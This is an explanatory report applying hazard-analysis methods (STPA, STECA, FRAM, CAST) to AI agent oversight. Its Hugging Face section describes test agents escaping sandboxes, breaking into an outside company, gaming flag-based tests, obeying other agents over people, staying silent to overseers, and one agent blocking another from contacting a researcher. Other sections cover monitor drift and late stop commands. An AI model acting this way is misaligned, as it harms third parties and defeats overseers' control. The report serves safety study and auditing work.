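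Such a test would hold real payments if the office ran it during the working day. Leveson and Thomas warn that testing can itself create hazards, and cite work by Dan Montes, a US Air Force test pilot, on applying STPA to flight tests. Leveson's lecture notes add that a simulated danger must not hide a real one. If the approvers know that today's alerts are a drill, they may ignore an alert about a real forgery.

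### From the analysis to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, observed that such arguments tend to be too abstract. A single step may rest on a large package of documents, and readers may be unable to trace its assumptions. They propose a standard pattern that builds the argument from fault trees, FMEA and STPA, and from the resulting requirements and design changes. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, link STPA to Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common way of drawing these arguments.

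*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* sets out a pattern for AI systems that follows the steps of the analysis. One branch of a constructed case for the payments office would run:

- **Top claim:** The office is acceptably safe to pay 600 invoices a day with these four agents.
- **Loss:** It is safe if it prevents L-1 and L-2.
- **Hazard:** It prevents L-1 if it prevents H-1 and H-3.
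- **Control action:** It prevents H-1 if it controls the release of payments.
- **Unsafe control action:** Releasing a payment is unsafe if the account is unconfirmed (UCA-6).
- **Scenario:** This could happen if an account changed after an approver had confirmed it.
- **Evidence:** The payment program enforces R-1, and in tests it refused payment in all 17 hazardous contexts.

The pattern makes the case easier to maintain, because engineers can see which claims depend on a part that has changed. *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* proposes generating the case from a computer model of the system, so that software can trace how a change affects the argument.

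Most lines of the argument depend on the list beneath them being complete. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that the pattern can build confidence that a case has missed no causes. However, the pattern can show only that every scenario on the list has an answer, not that a scenario is missing. A case for the payments office written before the analysts thought of H-3 would have looked just as complete.

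The evidence also varies in strength. A reviewer can inspect the program behind R-1 and repeat its tests, but the value of R-2 depends on how many forgeries the checking agent catches, which tests can only estimate. Claims about an agent that might conceal its aims are even harder to support. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, partly because of this problem. It argues in response that a company which deploys a model without such a safety case could still use STPA scenarios to judge the risk better.

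STPA also can't justify the word "acceptably" in the top claim. It can show the head of finance that up to 15 payments may leave after an alert and that each false alert delays another 30. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much money the company can afford to lose and how long its suppliers can wait.

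## Analysing a company whose AI agents change its own software

The payments office can let a reviewer inspect its software and repeat its tests, but an outsider analysing an AI company usually has only what the company publishes. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues tried three hazard analysis methods on such material. They analysed a generic AI company whose agents write code, run commands and change its infrastructure, possibly including the systems it uses to train and evaluate AI models.

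They based this company on laws in force and on safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. It doesn't represent any one of the three developers. They assumed that it protects its most sensitive resources, monitors its agents, has staff review agents' code before it enters the shared codebase, confines at least some agents to sandboxes (restricted computing environments), and investigates incidents. They wanted to know which dangers remain despite these safeguards.

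They asked whether the published plan for controlling the agents is complete (STECA), how that control could fail (STPA), and whether controls that work at first could weaken through ordinary use (FRAM). They didn't estimate probabilities, because nobody has an established way to break a loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case has happened from which to calculate a rate. Tests of how AI models are inclined to behave are also too immature to supply the numbers.

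### Checking the written plan

Engineers usually analyse hazards once they have a detailed design, when changes are already expensive. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015) proposed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) for an earlier stage, when there is only a concept of operations, a document that describes in prose who will do what in a planned system. The analysts turn the prose into a control structure, then check whether every control loop is complete, whether the controllers' responsibilities cover safety, and whether controllers that affect one another coordinate. Fleming, whose thesis Leveson supervised, demonstrated the method on a concept the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing.

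Suppose a description of the constructed payments office said only that "payments will stop if there are signs of fraud". An analyst using STECA would ask who stops the payments, how that person learns of the signs, and how they find out that payments have stopped.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public documents. In a first pass, they marked each part of the control structure as explicit in those documents, implied by them or absent. They filled gaps only with practices so common in the industry that a company's failure to mention them wouldn't suggest it lacked them. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts. If this evidence can't settle whether a company meets a requirement, they turn it into a request for disclosure. The paper gives no tally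 for the second pass, so its main results come from the first.

The control structure has 15 controllers and 21 rows, each of which links a controller and its control action to a process and a feedback channel. The first pass produced about 50 items. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring, access controls and code review, so most of the questions there were about whether a control was fast or extensive enough. They contained much less about who sets policy. The main gaps were:

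| Gap | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| A control action with no named executor | Maintaining the policy on what an agent may access; assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter; pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model; reporting serious incidents to the regulator |
| An enforcement mechanism with no named author of its policy | Access controls; lists of permitted commands; automated tests for code changes that weaken security; sandboxes |
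| Authority to widen deployment but not to narrow it | A senior safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents name nobody who may withdraw that permission |

The second gap matters because a sandbox enforces whatever policy someone gives it, even a bad one. Code reviewers check one change at a time, so they might reasonably approve each of 20 exceptions to a policy without anyone asking what an agent can do with all 20.

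Another row of the same control structure partly closes the third gap by giving the safety officer authority to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents therefore name someone who can set limits in advance, but not anyone who must reduce a model's access once it is in use. They also describe no feedback the safety officer could use to decide when to reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues caution that a controller missing from the public record may still exist inside a company. They consider its absence from the record more serious where the law imposes a duty, because they expect outsiders to be able to verify that the company has carried it out. California's SB 53, for example, imposes a duty to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use. But companies send summaries of these assessments to the state confidentially, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill,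 so the state may be able to check them even though the public can't.

### A stop command that arrives too late

The STPA analysis uses a simpler control structure with three controllers. The safety and security team oversees the agent, software engineers give it work, and the agent changes the codebase. The losses are the company's own, and the analysts identified eight hazards that could lead to them:

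- An AI system has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adds AI output to its software without an effective independent check.
- Automated systems filter all the critical feedback before a person sees it.
- The safeguards don't match the model's abilities or autonomy.
- The company gives an AI system a task beyond what it has validated the system to do.
- Agents act faster than people can detect and stop them.
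- An AI system influences the criteria, tools or data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- Technical dependencies prevent the company from safely shutting an AI system down or reversing its changes.

Carlucci and colleagues discuss two types of scenario that could explain why the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output. In the first, the team correctly sees the need to stop the agent, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the second, a warning exists but reaches the team late.

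The remedy depends on the cause, as it did with the late freeze in the payments office. A faster alert system would help in the second case, but in the first the company would have to let the team on duty stop an agent without asking permission.

Their full table links two more types of scenario to the same late command. The warning may be lost in a large volume of routine data, or other software may have picked up the harmful output before the command arrived. In the second case, a stop command can't undo the harm, so the company also needs a way to find and recall what the agent has already produced.

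But the links in the table are incomplete. The table links the late stop command to the hazards of excess permissions, unchecked output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard it fits best, that agents act faster than people can stop them. An engineer who started from that hazard and followed the links would miss the late stop command. The number of entries may be part of the reason. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into the 35 types in the table. The researchers checked the scenarios but advise readers to treat the list as a set of candidates.

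The control structure also ends at the safety team and includes no executives or regulators. It therefore can't show what happens if nobody has the authority to order a pause, although the researchers had raised that question in their STECA analysis. They ran the three methods in parallel for practical reasons, but recommend that future teams start with STECA, use the gaps it identifies to inform STPA, and finish with FRAM.

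### When ordinary variation combines

Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). *Introduction to FRAM* attributes both successes and failures to the variability of everyday work. People adjust what they do to the time and information they have. This usually works, but several small variations can reinforce one another and produce a large effect, which Hollnagel compares to resonance.

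A FRAM model consists of activities, called functions, instead of controllers. Each function has up to six aspects. For an approver's phone call in the constructed payments office, they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | The approver's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | A notice that an account has changed |
| Output | What it produces | A confirmed or rejected account |
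| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The office has a phone number that it trusts |
| Resource | What it uses up | The approver's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The office's policy on confirming accounts |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The departure of the next batch |

Two functions are coupled if the output of one is an input, resource or other aspect of the other. In Hollnagel's (2017) method, analysts first state what they want to model. They then describe the functions, work out how much each one's output varies in practice, and look for combinations of variations that could produce resonance. Finally, they propose ways to monitor and manage the variation. As an example of resonance, before the office adopted R-1, a slightly late notice and a slightly rushed approver, neither of them unusual, could together have delayed a call until after the batch had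 left.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled the AI company with six functions:

| Function | Who performs it | How its output varies |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with an AI agent | Developer | Instructions are precise or vague; approvals are careful or automatic |
| Write and run code | AI agent | Code is sound or subtly wrong; the explanation is accurate or misleading |
| Add changes to the codebase | Automated tests and human reviewers | Review is thorough or cursory |
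| Monitor the agent | Automated monitors and analysts | Risk scores are more or less accurate, and may arrive after the company has accepted the code |
| Provide computing infrastructure | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team and management | Treated as stable, except when studying drift |

The decision to accept a change depends on the developer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. Variations from different sources are therefore most likely to combine at this decision. The researchers found four patterns in which control could weaken without anything breaking.

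The first is correlated drift. Over weeks or months, a company grants exceptions to its permissions, removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same review rules as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures for speed and fewer false alarms drive them all, so the controls weaken together. If three checks each catch 90% of faulty changes and their errors are independent, one faulty change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check slips to 80%, eight in 1,000 get through, and if the checks also come to miss the same faults, the number could reach 200. Someone who looked at only one check would see its catch rate fall from 90% to 80% and miss the much larger rise in faulty changes that get past all three.

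The second pattern is a sudden change of model. The company upgrades the agent overnight but leaves its monitoring set up for the previous model. The mismatch is immediate, so a company that looks only for gradual trends might notice it too late.

In the third pattern, agent-written code becomes the baseline. An agent's changes enter the codebase, which the agent then reads as context for its next task. After many rounds, the tests, documentation and examples that people use to recognise unusual code are increasingly the agent's own work. A mistake the agent makes regularly may come to look normal, even if the agent doesn't intend it.

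In the fourth pattern, a reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code, and so may read what the code is supposed to do and then look for confirmation. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. A company could test the claim by planting faults in the code, giving the explanation to only half of its reviewers, and comparing how many faults each group finds.

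This would be worth doing because the patterns are still hypotheses. FRAM is meant for work as people actually do it, which analysts learn by observation. These analysts had only documents about how work is supposed to happen, so they could show that drift is possible given how the functions depend on one another, but not that it is happening in any company. They also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

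The method normally assumes that technology varies little, but an AI agent's output can vary as much as a person's, and much faster, so the researchers had to set this assumption aside. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do their job under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against the controls. For that case, analysts would need STPA's scenarios about an agent with its own aims.

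### Measures for the public and for an auditor

The gaps found with STECA and STPA are mostly structural. A company could close many of them by publishing who holds each responsibility and how information reaches them. Readers can't tell from such a description whether controls are drifting. Suppose reviewers can carefully check 200 changes a day, and agents submit 150 a day at first but 10% more each month. An auditor in the first month would find that reviewers have time to spare. After four months, agents would submit about 220 changes a day, more than reviewers can carefully check, even though nobody has changed the review policy.

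Carlucci and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider requiring companies to disclose operational measures at regular intervals. The table lists the main ones, with a problem that each might reveal:

| Measure | Problem it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of agents' activity that the company monitors | Agents have moved into work that nobody watches |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | Stop commands arrive too late |
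| Number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity | Reviewers have less time for each change |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers are accepting the agent's explanation without checking the code |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxing | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |

Publishing some of these figures in detail could help an attacker. The researchers propose that companies put totals or redacted figures in their public safety reports and give the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted third party.

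The auditor would also need the full data to interpret the public figures. An average time from alert to intervention can hide a few very slow cases, and a company could improve its average by raising more alerts that are trivial to resolve. The researchers didn't rank their hazards and patterns by likelihood or severity, because they had no record of how often anything happens. Someone with the full data could begin to rank them.

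### Which gaps have closed since June 2026

The analysis relied on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2.0 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the companies explain how they manage severe risks. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. These and other documents allow a partial check of the gaps.

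**Assessing catastrophic risk.** Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The policy's change log shows no change since version 3.0 in who approves these reports, so even in June this gap was probably narrower than the analysis suggested.

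The policy leaves the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires to other documents. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this law, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May that covers both SB 53 and European rules. Carlucci and colleagues list neither framework among their sources, so some of the controllers they marked as absent may have existed but not appeared in the documents they used.

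The gap in incident reporting has narrowed, because a regulator now knows which legal entity is answerable. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with European rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC with Californian ones, and an incident plan covers investigation and external reporting. To complete the control loop, an analyst would still need to know which team or officer files the report.

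**Pausing or restricting a model.** Later events justified the researchers' caution about silence in public documents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company intended to release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after a model in training reached the internet when it should not have been able to. Someone at OpenAI clearly had the authority to order these pauses, whether or not the earlier documents named that person.

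OpenAI has also released figures relevant to the late stop command. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was faster than the 30-minute delay assumed in the analysis. According to IT之家, a central "Control Room" can also halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command, without relying on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism.

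These improvements speed up the alert and the delivery of the command, but not the investigation and decision by people, which is where the scenario of a slow decision procedure occurs. The figures of 15 and three minutes also come from a single incident during training, whereas the analysis concerned agents that staff use for everyday work. Business Today also reports that OpenAI replayed records of a July incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and later breached the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system.

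**Narrowing deployment.** This gap remains largely open. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and again before external release. An advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. These reviews control when a company widens a model's use, but they don't ensure that someone will narrow that use if conditions change between reviews.

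At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. But it commits to delaying development and deployment only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The policy doesn't name anyone who must withdraw a model already in internal use, or the evidence that should prompt this. The first version of the policy was firmer in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

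**Setting the policies that mechanisms enforce.** This gap is also largely unaddressed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies. But a company can have a safety officer and a board committee without specifying who decides what a sandbox permits. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who writes such rules.

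The policy provides some feedback on drift. Anthropic commits to either keeping its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes or reporting noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. Anthropic also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. These reports could reveal a large change within three to six months, but they are less likely to reveal many small exceptions, since each may seem too minor to report.

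**Opening the records to an auditor.** Anthropic's arrangements for external review resemble the proposed division between public figures and confidential data. The reviewers see the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their comments. They may not have a financial interest in the company. The policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of the public version.

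The reviewers also assess the report's reasoning. The policy's list of required contents doesn't include code reviewers' workload, the quality of sampled reviews or the age of exceptions. A third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not how well the safeguards work. A company could pass that check in a year when its code reviewers had half as much time for each change as before.

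## Investigating an accident with the same model

A company can pass such a check and still have an accident. Investigators can then use CAST, a method based on STAMP, to go back through the control structure.

### The five parts of an investigation

Leveson set out the method in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). An investigation has five parts:

1. Investigators assemble the facts. They define the system, the loss, the hazard and the constraints that should have prevented it, and list the events without saying who was at fault.
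2. They model the control structure as it was at the time.
3. They examine each controller, usually working upwards from the physical process. They ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense to it at the time.
4. They look for factors that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, safety culture, pressure on budgets and gradual changes in how people work.
5. They write recommendations, make someone responsible for each, and arrange to find out whether the changes worked.

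Leveson advises against writing that a person "failed to" do something, because the phrase is a judgement and discourages further questions. Investigators know after an accident which warning mattered, but the people involved may have seen it among dozens that didn't.

Suppose the constructed payments office had an accident before it adopted its three requirements. It paid a forged account in the 10:45 batch, and the freeze took effect at 10:50. Someone looking for a single root cause might stop at the approver who left the alert until later, and recommend more training. CAST's third part gives several answers:

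| Controller | What it did | Why this made sense at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Changed the account on a forged request | The request looked like earlier genuine ones |
| Payments agent | Paid the new account | The supplier was on its list of confirmed suppliers |
| Approver | Dealt with other alerts first | The alert had a low risk score |
| Head of finance | Let payments continue while approvers checked accounts | The daily reports showed payments leaving on time and no fraud |

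Training the approver would change only one row. If the investigators ask why the controls did not prevent the payment, they also find that the payments agent received no notice of the change of account, and that the head of finance received no figures on unconfirmed accounts. Leveson uses John Carroll's phrase "root cause seduction" for the appeal of a single cause, which gives people the impression that removing it will prevent the next accident.

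CAST covers only the controls involved in one accident. An investigation of this payment would probably not reveal that the office might pay the same invoice twice, so the office would still need STPA.

### A fatal crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's automated driving system was active at the time, and the operator in the driver's seat had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

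The RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, published a CAST analysis of the crash. It compared CAST with other methods, including the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), and judged them on methodological and practical criteria and on how well they reflected seven principles about collisions. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists four systems methods that researchers have used widely since 2000: CAST, HFACS, FRAM and AcciMap, which maps causes across the levels of an organisation.

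The official findings also show how CAST's questions apply at each level. The reading in this table is the author's, not the RAC Foundation's:

| Level | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | It detected the pedestrian but had difficulty classifying her | The ability to brake hard in an emergency, or to alert the operator |
| Operator | She did not intervene in time | A warning from the software |
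| Uber's managers | They relied on the operator to make up for what the software couldn't do | An effective check that operators were watching the road |
| Regulators | They let the test take place on a public road | A federal review before such tests |

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause because she had been looking at her phone. A search for one root cause could stop there and miss Uber's design decisions. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* cites the NTSB's preliminary finding that, 1.3 seconds before impact, the software determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic driving, and had not designed the system to alert the operator.

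Disabling the braking made sense if false detections would otherwise have made the car stop suddenly in traffic. But the software then relied on the operator to respond in an emergency without alerting them to it. A more attentive operator might have prevented this crash, but the design would have left the next distracted operator in the same position.

Uber's managers had authority over most of these conditions. According to BTW Media, they chose the routes and the maximum speed, wrote the phone policy, and decided whether one or two people would staff a car and how often supervisors would check video of the operators. The video could reveal a distracted operator only if someone watched it. According to METRO Magazine, the NTSB found that an "inadequate safety culture" at the Uber division contributed to the crash, and it asked federal regulators to create a review process for automated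 test vehicles.

### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Neither investigation used CAST. The analysis below is this report's interpretation of their findings, not a published CAST analysis.

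The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. It relied instead on sandboxes that were meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The main events were:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a message for other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages.
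- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it.
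- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' role in the attack, and it stopped the evaluations.

The hazard was that agents under test could act on systems outside the test. The main constraint was therefore that agents must not reach such systems, and that OpenAI must detect and stop any that did.

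The repair on 5 July shows the limits of treating one cause at a time. The responders blocked the weakness the agents had used and removed the shared credentials, which also erased the message board. Within two days of the rebuilt service coming online, agents had found another way to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that set up the new message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. The model could have kept what it learned from using the service even after OpenAI repaired it.

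### Why joining the attack made sense to the agents

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these 198. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such tasks as lacking "a safe exit". An agent could stop trying, but models seldom did. OpenAI also found that their training had rewarded some ways of getting round obstacles.

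The agents also had a false process model of the test. They had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but expected the scoring system to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. But OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

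Better information about the scoring might have prevented this attack, but it would have made cheating on the test easier. The remedy would be to make the test harder to cheat on and to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

Wijk and colleagues found agents that understood the limits of their assignment and wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One gave its reason for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few held back on ethical grounds, and one stopped another from emailing a researcher to ask for access to data.

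Agents used the message board to give one another assignments, impose holds and veto plans. No person had given them this authority, but many agents treated the messages as commands. A system designer would have classed these messages as information at most. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents also did work that became harmful only once others had built on it, so the attack included unsafe combinations of actions as well as individually unsafe ones.

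No agent tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. The reasons the agents gave included that reporting was not part of their task and that they had no user to tell. Some raised the problem on the message board instead. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the agents had no obvious reporting channel.

### Why the warnings did not stop the evaluations

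Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. This is accurate, but an investigator using CAST would ask what each warning looked like to the people who received it.

One team noticed the activity in May, nearly seven weeks before the attack, and the responders on 27 June identified the message board two weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. They knew about an administrator-level security breach, and they closed the route used for it. Given what they knew, resuming the evaluations may have seemed reasonable.

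OpenAI's process model was also wrong after the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July.

The evaluation staff had a sensible reason for reducing the safeguards, since a test with full safeguards would not show what a model could do. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It would need to check whether using them also lowered the agents' scores on the test. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding rather than in research tests.

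The gaps at each level were roughly as follows:

| Level | Missing constraint | Missing feedback | Missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A rule, and training to follow it, that they must stop when a task has no permitted solution | A way to report impossible tasks or other agents' misconduct to people | A reliable way to tell an authorised command from another agent's request |
| Evaluation and response staff | Separation between agents inside the services they share | Alerts based on the agents' reasoning and messages | A named person who had to decide whether to stop a run after an alert |
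| Company | A threshold at which signs of misaligned behaviour must stop a run | A route for the observations from May and June to reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Clear rights to pause, isolate and restart research systems |

The last column is the least certain for staff and company. OpenAI says it will clarify who may make these decisions, which suggests this was unclear before, but the technical report doesn't describe the earlier arrangements in detail.

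OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but its parts were not new. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and OpenAI's later review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent during training. The fourth part of CAST is to look for this kind of gradual change, which is hard to see when separate teams respond to separate alerts.

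### What the investigations leave unknown

CAST depends on learning why people acted as they did, but little evidence about the staff has been published. It doesn't show why on-call staff thought the run on 27 June could continue, whom the team told after seeing the activity in May, or what the people who approved the restart on 7 July knew. It also doesn't show whether deadlines or staffing influenced these decisions. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

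Wijk and colleagues could not fill these gaps, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its response and the origins of the behaviour in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that they examined only a narrow period. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and could have misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

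They also could not explain why the attack subsided. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Crediting OpenAI's controls with ending the attack would therefore be a mistake.

METR has called for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, and could take weeks or months. "Root cause" here covers more than a single error, but a CAST investigation would also examine the decisions of staff and managers. OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation, whereas a government agency decided what to investigate after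 the Tempe crash. A commenter on a copy of the investigation posted to the forum LessWrong wanted AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access the NTSB has, or a law requiring them to do so after sufficiently severe incidents.

### Checking the recommendations against the accident

OpenAI's plan of action covers all three levels. It includes stronger isolation, training against unauthorised communication, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a procedure for escalating signs of misalignment. The plan in the technical report doesn't include a channel for agents to report an impossible task or another agent's conduct. A CAST investigator would probably recommend one, although agents that wanted to keep cheating might not use it.

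Investigators can check a recommendation by asking what it would have changed at each step of the accident. Under one new rule, responders to the most severe alerts from reasoning monitors are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the run if the monitors had rated it severe enough. But the alert that day came from a security tool that had detected scanning inside the network. Unless the rule also covers such alerts, on-call staff could make the same decision again.

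## Judging an analysis by what it finds, costs and misses

A reviewer usually has to judge a hazard analysis before any accident has shown what it missed. Length is a poor guide to quality, because a long analysis can repeat itself and still omit an important controller.

### Checking a finished analysis

Reviewers can start by checking the links in both directions. Each requirement should trace back to a loss, and each unsafe control action (UCA) should lead forward to either a requirement or a recorded decision to accept the risk. The constructed payments office fails the forward check because six of its eight UCAs, including UCA-5 (paying an unmatched invoice), have no requirement.

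Even experts leave out links between hazards and losses. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o whether each of 75 hazard-loss pairs from Leveson and Thomas's handbook should be linked. In the radiation therapy example, it linked eight pairs, twice as many as the handbook does. Some of the extra links looked like real omissions. For instance, the handbook does not link the hazard of needlessly exposing a bystander to radiation to the loss of a bystander being injured.

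Coverage is just as easy to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, in which ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model must then fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. Reviewers can hold human analysts to the same rule. The payments office now has nine control actions, counting the checking agent's automatic hold. Its UCAs cover three of them: freezing payments, lifting a freeze and releasing a payment. The other six leave up to 24 questions open, such as what happens if an approver confirms an account too late.

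Feedback needs a separate check, because the four types apply only to commands. For each feedback path, the reviewer asks what the controller would do if the information were missing, late or wrong. For example, if the bank's receipt never arrived, the payments agent might treat the payment as failed and send it again.

The reviewer should also look for scenarios in which nothing breaks. If nearly all the scenarios begin with a crashed program, a lost message or a careless person, the analysts have probably done a failure analysis and called it STPA. The reviewer can test for this by picking a hazard and asking how it could arise while every controller followed its instructions.

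Finally, the analysis should record its assumptions, who made them and why. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), named after a measure of model performance called area under the curve, draws lessons for AI from past disasters. One case is Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test by the risk department showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. A reviewer who saw only the revised model might have found nothing wrong.

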